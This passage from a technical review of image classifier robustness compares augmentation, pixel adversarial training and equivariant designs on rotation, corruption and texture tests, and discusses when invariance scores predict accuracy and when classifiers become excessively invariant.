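The strongest results above come from networks tested on the transformations they trained on. In 2020, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet34 networks on CIFAR-10 with clockwise rotations only, then tested them at anticlockwise angles as well. The table gives accuracy at single angles, with anticlockwise angles shown as negative, and two averages calculated from the published figures. The first average covers the four angles from −60 to −15 degrees, and the second the five from 0 to 60.

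| Training | −60° | −30° | 0° | 30° | 60° | Average, −60° to −15° | Average, 0° to 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 38.7 | 83.6 | 45.6 | 25.8 | 37.9 | 51.4 |
| Vanilla | 22.3 | 43.2 | 81.2 | 59.7 | 79.2 | 39.4 | 72.2 |
| Vanilla + penalty | 32.0 | 54.9 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 82.8 | 49.4 | 80.3 |
| Worst-case | 33.8 | 38.4 | 74.7 | 87.8 | 86.3 | 38.2 | 84.6 |
| Worst-case + penalty | 40.1 | 48.5 | 87.1 | 88.7 | 88.2 | 49.7 | 88.3 |
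| Equivariant Transformer | 38.6 | 63.2 | 82.8 | 73.2 | 50.6 | 56.5 | 69.3 |

Without a penalty, neither form of augmentation helps much in the unfamiliar direction. The penalty adds 10 points there to vanilla augmentation and more than 11 to worst-case augmentation. Averaged over all nine angles, as in the paper, worst-case augmentation with the penalty scores 71.1 per cent and the Equivariant Transformer 63.6 per cent. Five of those angles are in the set that the worst-case networks trained on. At the other four, the Equivariant Transformer is ahead by almost seven points.

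Training on the extremes also leaves a dip in accuracy between them. With vanilla augmentation, accuracy is about 80 per cent at 0 and 60 degrees but 59.7 per cent at 30. Wang and colleagues justify this kind of training by assuming that the outputs differ most between the two extremes, but the dip suggests that this assumption can fail once a network has trained on them. The penalty reduces the dip, and training on every angle removes it.

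The appendix contains a similar test of the original five methods, with smaller networks and other kinds of change. The table gives average accuracy on changes outside each set: anticlockwise rotations of 15 and 30 degrees, contrast changes that brighten the image (those in the set darken it), and stronger texture removal.

| Test | None | Vanilla | Vanilla + penalty | Worst-case | Worst-case + penalty |
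|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST rotation | 89.1 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 59.8 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-10 rotation | 46.3 | 51.0 | 44.1 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| MNIST contrast | 29.9 | 60.4 | 65.1 | 46.5 | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-10 contrast | 26.1 | 37.3 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 47.9 |
| MNIST texture | 94.6 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 texture | 30.8 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 52.1 | 58.9 |

On MNIST rotation, worst-case augmentation without a penalty is almost 30 points worse than no augmentation, because the model had learned clockwise tilts at the expense of anticlockwise ones. On CIFAR-10 rotation, adding the penalty to vanilla augmentation lowers accuracy by seven points, although it raised accuracy with the larger ResNet34. A penalty may therefore help at unseen angles, but not reliably.

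On MNIST, worst-case augmentation with the consistency penalty had a robust accuracy of 98.9 per cent and by far the highest invariance score on the contrast set. On brightened digits, which are not in that set, its accuracy was 48.4 per cent, below the 60.4 per cent of vanilla augmentation. The robust accuracy and invariance score in the main table are correct for the six changes in the set, but they don't predict how well the network handles other changes.

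The gains were smaller still on a different kind of image. Wang and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet photographs with the contrast set and tested them on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same thousand classes. Accuracy was 12.0 per cent without the contrast changes, 13.6 with vanilla augmentation and 14.9 with worst-case augmentation and the consistency penalty.

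## Does adversarial training on pixel perturbations make a classifier more invariant?

Pixel adversarial training makes a classifier steadier under some kinds of blur, and probably under noise, but less steady under fog. The evidence on rotation also points to a loss of invariance, although accuracy on rotated images hardly changes. The usual version of the training relies on an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of training images it works as follows:

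1. Add a small random change to each image, with no pixel value moving by more than a bound ε.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on each pixel value, and move every value one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring any value that has moved by more than ε back to the limit, and repeat step 2 several times.
4. Update the network's weights to lower the loss on the resulting images, using their original labels.

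On CIFAR-10, Kamath and colleagues perturbed the images in ten steps of 2/255 with bounds of up to 8/255, so a pixel value could change by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

A modest rotation changes some pixel values by far more than that bound allows. If we turn a 32-pixel image by ten degrees, a point near the middle of one side moves by almost three pixels. Where this shift crosses an edge between black and white, a pixel value can change by all 255 levels, 32 times the bound. The total distance, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, is larger too. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, that distance is 1.74. A rotation that changes only one value in twenty by half the full range gives a distance of 6.2, so the training images include nothing like a rotated copy.

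A classifier that is invariant to rotation isn't necessarily robust to pixel changes either. Kamath and colleagues point out that rotating an image together with its perturbation doesn't alter the size of the perturbation's largest pixel change. The attack therefore fools an exactly invariant classifier equally often at every angle, but that rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

### Rotation training lowers pixel robustness

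Kamath and colleagues plot two curves for each network, neither of which uses the true labels. The invariance profile shows the rate of invariance, which is the average share of predicted labels that stay the same after a random rotation, as the range of angles grows from 0 to ±180 degrees. The robustness profile shows the share of predicted labels that stay the same after a PGD attack as the perturbation limit ε grows.

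They tested ordinary convolutional networks and group-equivariant versions of the same networks. They built a small network for MNIST, used VGG16 and ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and used mainly ResNet18 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. They trained each network several times, widening the range of random rotations each time, and then attacked it on upright images.

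Training on a wider range of rotations improved the invariance profile and lowered the robustness profile of both ordinary and equivariant networks. A VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 180 degrees was more invariant to large rotations than one trained with up to 60 degrees, but it was easier to attack. Perturbations of at most 2/255 changed the 180-degree network's predicted label on more than half of the images. Training on a wider range of shifts, alone or combined with rotations, gave the same pattern.

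On MNIST, under attacks with a bound of 0.3, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from around 65 per cent when it was trained without rotated images to 20 per cent when it was trained on the full range of rotations. Kamath and colleagues also estimated the average distance an upright image has to move before its label changes. This fell from about 5 to below 4, so learning the rotations seems to have brought the class boundaries closer to the images.

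On CIFAR-10, the loss of robustness from training on rotated images is visible at a bound of 2/255 but not at 8/255. At 8/255, the VGG16 trained without rotated images classified 0.05 per cent of the attacked images correctly, and the one trained with them classified 0.00 per cent. Neither network had pixel adversarial training, so both had almost no robustness to lose at that bound.

### Pixel training lowers agreement more clearly than accuracy

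Kamath and colleagues trained networks against PGD with increasingly large bounds. On MNIST, the network trained with a bound of 0.3 kept its label under random rotation less often than the one trained with 0.1. The invariance profile also fell as the bound increased for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet. They found the same trend when they repeated the CIFAR-10 test with TRADES, a training method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues.

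These profiles are better evidence about invariance than accuracy curves would be. Pixel adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so the classifier's accuracy curve starts lower and may stay lower even if rotation harms it no more than a standard classifier. But the rate of invariance is always 100 per cent at zero rotation, whatever the clean accuracy.

Pixel adversarial training hardly changed the accuracy of a VGG16 on rotated CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network scored 92.89 per cent on upright images and 33.99 per cent under random rotations of up to 180 degrees. The network trained on pixel perturbations with a bound of 8/255 scored 80.08 and 33.07 per cent. The 0.9-point loss under rotation is about the size of the reported spread between runs. The adversarially trained network kept a slightly larger share of its upright accuracy under rotation, 41 per cent compared with 37 per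 cent for the ordinary network.

We can work out what these accuracies imply for label agreement. If both the upright and the rotated image are labelled correctly, the labels agree, and if exactly one is, they differ. With clean accuracy C and average accuracy S on the changed images, where S is no higher than C, the average agreement lies between

C + S − 1 and 1 − (C − S)

The ordinary network's agreement is therefore between 26.9 and 41.1 per cent, and the pixel-trained network's is between 13.2 and 53.0 per cent. The ranges overlap, so the accuracies alone can't show whether agreement fell. The invariance profiles for VGG16 show agreement falling as the bound grows, but Kamath and colleagues give them only as curves.

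### The theoretical argument

Kamath and colleagues also prove that a trade-off must occur in an artificial two-class problem. Each example has a label Y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- **One strong feature, X₀**, equals the label with probability p, which is at least one half, and has the opposite sign otherwise.
- **Many weak features, X₁ to X_d**, are independent and normally distributed. Feature t has a mean of 2cₜY/√d and a standard deviation of 1, where each cₜ is +1 or −1 in a fixed pattern.

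A rotation moves the weak features in a cycle and leaves X₀ in place, just as a quarter turn moves the pixels of an image around its centre. An attack may change each feature by up to 4/√d, which is small when d is large.

Each weak feature is a poor predictor by itself, but a classifier that adds them up with the signs cₜ is at least 97 per cent accurate. Rotation can reduce accuracy in this problem. With a suitable pattern of signs and p close to one half, the most accurate classifier for upright examples is at most 85 per cent accurate on shifted ones, although a classifier designed for that particular shift would reach 97 per cent.

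The attack exploits the weak features. It moves each of their means from 2cₜY/√d to −2cₜY/√d, after which they are distributed exactly like those of the other class. Only X₀ still carries honest information. If a classifier has an accuracy a under the strongest attack and an average accuracy s on rotated examples, Kamath and colleagues prove that

s ≤ (1 − a) × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.6, a classifier that is 40 per cent accurate under attack can be at most 90 per cent accurate on rotated examples. Raising its accuracy under attack to 50 per cent lowers that limit to 75 per cent. The proof applies a known trade-off between accuracy and robustness to each shifted version of the data and averages the results.

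The theorem limits accuracy but not invariance, so its inequality gives no reason to expect the invariance profiles to fall. For example, a classifier that uses only the sign of X₀ never changes its label under either a shift or an attack, because a shift leaves X₀ in place and an attack of size 4/√d is too small to reverse its sign. Its label agreement is 100 per cent under both, while its accuracy is p.

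The artificial rotation is also much milder than a real one. It changes the mean of each weak feature by at most 4/√d, so an attack within the bound can reproduce its effect on the data. This means accuracy on rotated examples cannot be lower than accuracy under the strongest attack. Real rotations lie far outside the pixel bound, and the VGG16 trained on pixel perturbations was less accurate under rotation (33 per cent) than under attack (45 per cent). The inequality also does not explain the gradual decline as rotation ranges or pixel bounds grow, a gap that Kamath and colleagues acknowledge.

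### Training for both at once

The simplest approach, training for one property and then the other, did not produce both because the second stage erased the gains from the first. Kamath and colleagues therefore developed CuSP, a method that rotates each training image at random and then perturbs its pixels. The range of angles and the pixel bound both start small and grow each time the learning rate drops. The table gives percentage accuracies for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The attacks use a bound of 8/255, and the rotations are random angles of up to 180 degrees either way. The CuSP rows use ranges of 120, 150 and 180 degrees with bounds of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

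| Training | Under attack | Clean | Under rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 92.89 | 33.99 |
| Rotation | 0.00 | 85.00 | 83.78 |
| Pixel adversarial | 44.88 | 80.08 | 33.07 |
| Pixel adversarial, then rotation | 0.00 | 85.46 | 83.99 |
| Rotation, then pixel adversarial | 45.80 | 81.03 | 33.19 |
| Both together, at full strength | 32.79 | 54.60 | 53.69 |
| CuSP | 36.01 | 64.96 | 61.41 |
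| Rotation, then CuSP | 37.16 | 66.58 | 63.04 |

CuSP does better in all three columns than training with both at full strength, but the trade-off remains. Even when it starts with rotation training, the CuSP network is almost 8 points less accurate under attack than the pixel-trained network and almost 21 points less accurate under rotation than the rotation-trained one. Its clean accuracy is 26 points below the ordinary network's.

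Most of CuSP's gain under rotation comes from starting with weak pixel attacks. When only the pixel bound grew and training used the full rotation range from the start, accuracy under rotation was 61.07 per cent, almost the same as with CuSP. When only the rotation range grew and training used the full pixel bound from the start, it was 55.54 per cent. Growing the rotation range helped more under attack, where it raised accuracy from 32.79 to 35.57 per cent.

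CuSP's advantage was smaller on ResNet18, where it gave 38.84 per cent under attack and 68.67 per cent under rotation, compared with 38.00 and 64.53 per cent for full-strength training. Part of the VGG16 result may therefore reflect how poorly full-strength training worked on that network.

The accuracies under attack don't depend much on the number of attack steps. Increasing the steps from 10 to 100 lowered the accuracy of a VGG16 trained on pixel perturbations only from 45.1 to 43.3 per cent. The rotation figures are averages over random angles, so worst-case accuracy over the same range would be lower.

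### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Adversarial training on pixel perturbations has mixed effects on other image changes. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared an ordinary Wide ResNet with one trained this way on CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10 images. The table gives selected accuracies, averaged over the five severity levels. The last two columns show where average label agreement must lie, using the limits from the rotation example. All figures are percentages.

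| Change | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, pixel-trained | Agreement, ordinary | Agreement, pixel-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.26 | 87.25 | 100 | 100 |
| Shot noise | 67.73 | 82.75 | 64.0–71.5 | 70.0–95.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.77 | 80.17 | 53.0–60.5 | 67.4–92.9 |
| Defocus blur | 84.56 | 83.55 | 80.8–88.3 | 70.8–96.3 |
| Brightness | 94.93 | 87.05 | 91.2–98.7 | 74.3–99.8 |
| Contrast | 82.25 | 77.00 | 78.5–86.0 | 64.3–89.8 |
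| Fog | 89.97 | 72.63 | 86.2–93.7 | 59.9–85.4 |

In this pair of networks, pixel adversarial training raised label agreement under glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, and lowered it under fog. The ranges don't overlap for either change, so both directions are certain for this pair. Agreement very probably rose under shot noise, the grain of a photograph taken in poor light.

The pixel-trained network is 5 points less accurate than the ordinary network on low-contrast images, but it was already 9 points less accurate on unmodified ones. Lowering the contrast reduces its accuracy by 10.3 points and the ordinary network's by 14.0. Its lower accuracy on low-contrast images is therefore not clear evidence that it is less invariant to contrast change.

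Averaging over severities may hide a larger effect at the strongest setting. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ford and colleagues, in which pixel adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85.66 to 55.29 per cent. If Ford's networks had similar clean accuracies, a drop of about 9 points in clean accuracy is too small to explain this loss of about 30 points.

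Yin and colleagues report that the same study found similar results on ImageNet-C. In their own ImageNet experiments, they trained a ResNet-50 with random pixel noise, a related method. Its accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 76.2 to 74.3 per cent, but it fell from 44.5 to 35.8 per cent under contrast change and from 57.2 to 47.4 per cent under fog. Under Gaussian noise, its accuracy rose from 44.9 to 69.6 per cent.

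With such mixed results, whether adversarial training appears to help can depend on the summary score used. Across all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, pixel adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77.3 to 81.0 per cent but worsened the mean corruption error from 100 to 108. That error is measured here relative to the ordinary network instead of AlexNet, so on brightness, where the ordinary network is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, an error of 13 per cent counts as more than double.

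### Why low-frequency changes are different

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. Noise changes neighbouring pixels independently, so much of it consists of fine, high-frequency patterns, and blur removes fine detail. Fog and contrast change broad areas together. For contrast, this follows from the ImageNet-C formula, where the new pixel value minus the old one is

−(1 − c)(x − μ)

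Lowering an image's contrast amounts to adding a faded negative of the image with its average colour removed. The change therefore has the same mix of frequencies as the photograph, and most of the variation in natural photographs is at low frequencies.

To test the explanation, they added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, with the same total strength each time, and recorded the error rate at each frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The pixel-trained network was far more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest. When they added random noise only at the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the pixel-trained one. The successful attacks on the pixel-trained network also shifted towards low frequencies.

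The explanation is that pixel adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail, so it relies more on broad patterns and performs worse when those change. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) explains the earlier findings the same way, and adds that models biased towards low frequencies do better under high-frequency noise and vice versa.

However, frequency does not explain all the results. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy under the most severe fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail without losing much accuracy, but can't do the same with broad patterns because these hold most of the information in a photograph.

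A network can become more robust to noise without these losses. AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations chosen to improve clean accuracy, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 94.6 per cent under fog and 95.3 per cent under contrast change, and improved it under every type of noise. Yin and colleagues had removed the brightness and contrast operations from the mixture, so the network had not trained on the contrast change used in the test.

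### Less texture, more shape

A network that ignores fine detail should depend less on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, an ordinary ResNet-50 gave a picture of a cat with elephant skin a 63.9 per cent probability of being an Indian elephant, and cat was not among its top three answers. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared ordinary networks with networks adversarially trained on pixel perturbations. They damaged the texture of test images with style transfer and extreme saturation, and removed the overall shape by cutting images into patches and shuffling them, which kept the texture within each patch. They found that adversarial training weakened the texture bias and made the networks rely more on shape. Maps of the pixels that most influenced each prediction supported this.

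This is evidence about which cues a network uses, but a network that follows shape can still change its label when texture disappears. The glass blur result is more direct evidence of invariance because label agreement rose, although that blur also distorts outlines.

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) examined individual units inside pixel-trained networks and found that most responded to simple, low-level features and were neither strongly shape-biased nor strongly texture-biased. The shift towards shape therefore doesn't mean that the network has learned to represent whole objects. These simple features could remain when fine texture is lost but change when the image is rotated, which would fit the poor rotation results.

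### Equivariant designs in 2025 and 2026

A network's design may provide pixel robustness along with invariance. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, added rotation-equivariant and scale-equivariant layers to ordinary convolutional networks. They report higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under PGD and a simpler one-step attack, without adversarial training. The best design ran the ordinary and equivariant layers side by side and joined their features.

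This result may be compatible with that of Kamath and colleagues, because the 2025 study changed the network's design, while they kept the design fixed and widened the range of rotations in training. In their study, robustness fell even for equivariant networks. Equivariant layers could make a network harder to attack even if rotation training makes the same network easier to attack.

The theory in the 2025 paper provides weaker support than its experiments. It proves that an equivariant network's margin is equally sensitive to pixel changes at every rotated version of an image, but that sensitivity could be high for all of them. The paper also acknowledges that equivariance mainly suppresses sensitivity to changes that follow the symmetry, such as a slight rotation, and leaves the network exposed to other changes, which a pixel attack can use.

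*Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) applies adversarial training to an equivariant classifier built for quantum computers. The attacks came from four substitute models: a simple classifier called LC, a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet18. Training on LC's attacks improved robustness to attacks from LC and the fully connected network much more than to attacks from the other two models, and it lowered clean accuracy. Removing one component of the classifier's features improved robustness to attacks from all four models and lowered clean accuracy less.

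Both recent studies suggest that design can reduce the trade-offs of pixel robustness. But they measure accuracy under attack, not how label agreement under rotation changes as pixel training gets stronger, so they don't overturn the 2021 results showing that invariance falls.

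## When does a high invariance score predict accuracy, and when does it mislead?

Among classifiers trained for accuracy in the usual ways, those with higher invariance scores are mostly more accurate. This makes the scores useful for predicting accuracy on unlabelled images. But the relationship is only statistical, and it can fail for a classifier trained or built to be invariant. A classifier can also be too invariant, keeping the same answer even after a change makes the image show something else.

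### Effective Invariance in 150 ImageNet models

Deng and colleagues compared accuracy with Effective Invariance (EI), which combines label agreement with confidence, across 150 models. Of these, 100 were trained only on the standard ImageNet training set, 15 also learned from large collections of unlabelled images, and 35 were first trained on much larger datasets. They measured EI under rotation by quarter turns and conversion to greyscale. The test sets included the ordinary ImageNet validation images, newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2), drawings (ImageNet-Sketch), artworks and other renditions (ImageNet-R), and photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them (ImageNet-A).

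They converted each model's accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. Then, for each test set, they plotted one point per model and measured how closely the points followed a straight line. In the table, r measures how close the points are to a rising line, and ρ compares only the rankings. Both are 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for no relationship. The last row covers ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions, and comes from the *Supplementary Document for On the Strong Correlation Between Model Generalization and Invariance*.

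| Test set | Rotation r | Rotation ρ | Greyscale r | Greyscale ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.929 | 0.927 | 0.868 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet-V2, version A | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.900 | 0.876 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.915 | 0.897 | 0.841 | 0.825 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.928 | 0.846 | 0.940 | 0.900 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.910 | 0.778 | 0.880 | 0.703 |
| ObjectNet | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.964 | 0.951 |

The relationship also held for 90 CIFAR-10 models and for 30 classifiers of animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, where r was 0.902 for rotation.

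Deng and colleagues then kept the model fixed and changed the test set, using the corrupted versions of ImageNet in ImageNet-C. A ResNet-152, a ViT and a DenseNet-121 were each more accurate on the sets where their EI was higher (r > 0.93 for each model). This suggests a way to estimate accuracy on a new set without labels. A user fits a line to accuracy and EI from several labelled sets, then uses the line to estimate accuracy from the new set's EI. However, all the ImageNet-C sets contain the same photographs, so a set with a different mix of classes may not fall on that line.

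Even with a correlation of 0.93, the typical distance from the line is 37 per cent of the overall spread in converted accuracies. The 150 models also range from the old VGG networks to recent transformers, and a wide range makes a correlation look stronger. If the scatter stayed the same but the candidates' EI scores were only a quarter as spread out, r would fall to about 0.53. Choosing between a few good models is therefore much harder than telling a good model from a poor one.

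### What agreement can establish without labels

When a transformation preserves the true label and the classifier gives two different labels, at least one of them is wrong. If G is the agreement between an image and one transformed copy, the average accuracy over originals and copies is therefore at most

(1 + G)/2

If a classifier's predictions for the original and transformed images agree 60 per cent of the time, its average accuracy across the two sets can't exceed 80 per cent, because at least one of two different predictions for the same object must be wrong. Low agreement therefore proves, without any labels, that the classifier makes errors.

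High agreement does not prove that a classifier is accurate. Renaming an accurate classifier's outputs, so that every "cat" becomes "dog", every "dog" becomes "fox" and so on round the list, leaves label agreement, confidence and EI unchanged but reduces accuracy almost to zero. No label-free score can detect the swap. In practice, training on labelled images matches the outputs to the right names, and invariance scores correlate with accuracy among models trained this way.

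Invariance and accuracy may also rise together because they have a common cause. Deng and colleagues point out that large training sets contain many geometric variations, and that models trained on them become both more invariant and more accurate. Increasing invariance by some other means may therefore not increase accuracy.

### Where the correlation weakens

In two earlier results, models designed or trained for invariance had higher invariance scores but lower accuracy. AFC, the shift-stable convolutional network, had higher label agreement than DINOv2 but lower accuracy. In the 2020 texture test on CIFAR-10, augmentation with a consistency penalty raised the nearest-neighbour score but lowered clean accuracy.

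Deng and colleagues found a milder case in their own data. Fourteen ResNet-50 models trained with strong augmentation, five of them with pixel adversarial training, followed the general trend on the validation images and on ImageNet-R but departed from it on ImageNet-A. The architecture may be partly responsible, because the photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen based on a ResNet-50's mistakes. It can't be the whole explanation, though, since three ResNet-50 models trained on more data stayed on the trend. Deng and colleagues also caution that networks designed for rotation invariance may show a very different relationship between invariance and accuracy.

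How well invariance predicts accuracy also depends on the score used. The next table gives the rank correlation ρ between accuracy and several rotation scores. Lower values of the two scores marked with an asterisk mean more invariance, so either one would need a strongly negative ρ to be useful.

| Score | Validation | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Invariance | 0.927 | 0.846 | 0.897 | 0.778 |
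| Label agreement, averaged | 0.973 | 0.870 | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| Change in accuracy* | −0.904 | −0.172 | −0.147 | −0.257 |
| Distance between probabilities* | −0.834 | −0.053 | 0.462 | −0.001 |
| Modified EI | 0.972 | 0.764 | 0.422 | 0.575 |

Every score predicts accuracy well on the validation images, but the two marked scores are nearly useless on other images. On drawings, the models whose probabilities changed more were somewhat more accurate. A weak model often spreads its probability thinly over many classes on drawings, so its probabilities can't change much. Change in accuracy has a related flaw, because a model that gets few drawings right can't lose much accuracy.

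Label agreement alone ranks the models slightly better than EI on two of the four sets. EI has a clear advantage only on drawings, and it loses that advantage if the zero it assigns for a changed label is replaced with a negative number that depends on how far the probabilities moved. This small change improves the ranking on validation images but cuts ρ on drawings from 0.897 to 0.422. A tester who chose between the two versions by their results on ordinary photographs would therefore choose the worse one for drawings.

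EI is also easy to inflate, since multiplying all the logits by a large number pushes confidence towards 1 without changing any predicted class. Anyone who selects models by EI, or trains them to increase it, therefore needs fresh labels to check that it still predicts accuracy.

### Stability as a warning about a single answer

In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich used stability to look for individual errors, which a test-set average can't identify. They made five altered copies of each image: one mirrored, one blurred horizontally, one without colour, one with 30 per cent more contrast and one with a mild brightness correction. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

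On STL-10, low confidence predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807. The amount the probabilities moved when the image was changed in a single way predicted them with an AUROC between 0.708 (greyscale) and 0.809 (mirroring), so movement alone was at best about as good as confidence. The best results came from a small network trained to predict errors from the logits for the original image and all five altered copies.

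| Test set | Detector with the original only | Detector with the copies added |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.848 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet | 0.866 | 0.875 |

The copies helped each time, but by less on the larger datasets. This fits Kalita and Singh's finding that logit movement hardly separates right answers from wrong ones when their margins are similar. Bahat and Shakhnarovich's detector needs no labels when used on new images, but they trained it on validation images whose labels showed which answers were wrong.

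With the same approach, the copies raised the average AUROC from 0.716 to 0.762 on images from classes that the classifier had never learned, a larger gain than for ordinary errors. Misclassified images of familiar classes also counted as detections, so the figure mixes the two tasks.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines transform consistency with two other signals to flag unfamiliar images. To measure consistency, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the probabilities for an image with those for its mirror image and for a slightly enlarged central crop. The second signal summarizes the size of the logits, and the third estimates how close the image is to a class boundary. Calibration needs only familiar images.

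On photographs altered by attack algorithms, the combination had a higher average AUROC than 15 other detectors on all four networks tested, though the values were only 0.62 to 0.72. On unaltered images from unfamiliar sources, it averaged 0.827, and seven of the 15 did better. A version without the transform comparison had a slightly higher AUROC on these images for two of the four networks. Transform consistency seems to be a useful supplement but not a strong detector by itself.

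Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the detector can defeat it. A good score is weaker evidence that the prediction is correct if someone has searched for images that achieve that score. They also warn that flips and crops can change the correct label for some classes, especially those involving orientation, digits or readable text. In those cases, a consistency check gives a better score to a classifier whose prediction stays the same when it should change.

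### The same answer for a different object

Researchers call a classifier excessively invariant if it keeps its answer although the true class has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these are the logits, and the classification ignores the rest. They made each test image in three steps:

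1. Take the logits from one photograph.
2. Take all the other numbers from a second photograph.
3. Run the network backwards on the combined list to produce an image.

The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the logits of the first. The network therefore gave identical probabilities for all 1,000 classes to images of entirely different things. It was about as accurate as a ResNet18, with an error rate of 29.5 per cent on standard ImageNet images compared with 30.4 per cent. An ordinary ResNet-152 can't run backwards, but a gradient search found images that looked like one photograph and had approximately the logits of another.

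These images are artificial, and nothing limits how much they differ from the original. A second experiment shows how the problem can arise in normal training. Jacobsen and colleagues gave each digit class in MNIST its own kind of background texture, trained networks on the result, and tested them on images that paired digits and textures at random. A ResNet that made no errors in training was wrong on 87.8 per cent of the test images, while random guessing would be wrong on 90 per cent. It had learned the textures, and its output hardly depended on the digits. In another version, the position of a single bright pixel indicated the class, and removing the pixel raised the ResNet's error rate from zero to 73.8 per cent.

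They attribute this to the usual training loss, which does not reward the network for using further evidence once a few features predict the label. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the network outputs that the first one does not use, while training the main network to prevent this. For the invertible network, this method lowered the test error from 73.7 to 60.0 per cent with textures and from 57.1 to 34.7 per cent with the single pixel. The larger gains highlighted in the paper are measured against the ResNet, so they also reflect the change of architecture.

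*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric example that shows why a normal test set can miss excessive invariance. The task is to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A classifier that ignores ten of the coordinates still gets almost every random point right. But scaling up only those ten coordinates can move a typical point from the inner sphere to the outer one, a distance of about 0.7. The classifier's answer stays the same because none of the coordinates it uses have changed.

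### Digits edited within the permitted range

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) asked whether robust classifiers keep their answers under small edits that change what people see. If large edits were allowed, any digit that a classifier misreads as an 8 would trivially count as an altered copy of every 8.

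The researchers started with 100 random MNIST test digits. For each one, a program searched the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved each pixel's value towards that digit's by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another version of the program changed as few pixels as possible, on average 26 of the 784 in its successful edits. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

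Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. The table shows how often they gave an edited digit a new label.

| Edit | New label |
|---|---|
| Few pixels, automatic | 55% |
| ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The paper counts an edit as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on the new label. But for the few-pixel edits, its three groups (new label, old label and no consensus) add up to 107 images out of 100. The 2019 version lists 48, 34 and 18, which add up to 100, but still gives the success rate as 55 per cent. The 55 per cent probably includes every image whose most common label was new, even if fewer than 70 per cent of the people agreed on it.

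Tramèr and colleagues next tested several classifiers on the digits that people had relabelled. Binary-ABS is a robust classifier that first reduces each image to black and white. The percentages show how often each classifier agreed with the people.

| Edit | Undefended ResNet-18 | Pixel adversarial training, ε = 0.3 | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Few pixels | 80% | 56% | 47% |
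| ε = 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| ε = 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The row for ε = 0.3 covers only 21 images, of which the ResNet-18 classified seven correctly and the other two networks none. In the 2019 version, the undefended network also got none of them right, so the comparison with a single undefended network is fragile. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence with a series of networks trained with bounds from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training bound, the less often the network agreed with people on the edited digits, and even networks trained with bounds below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

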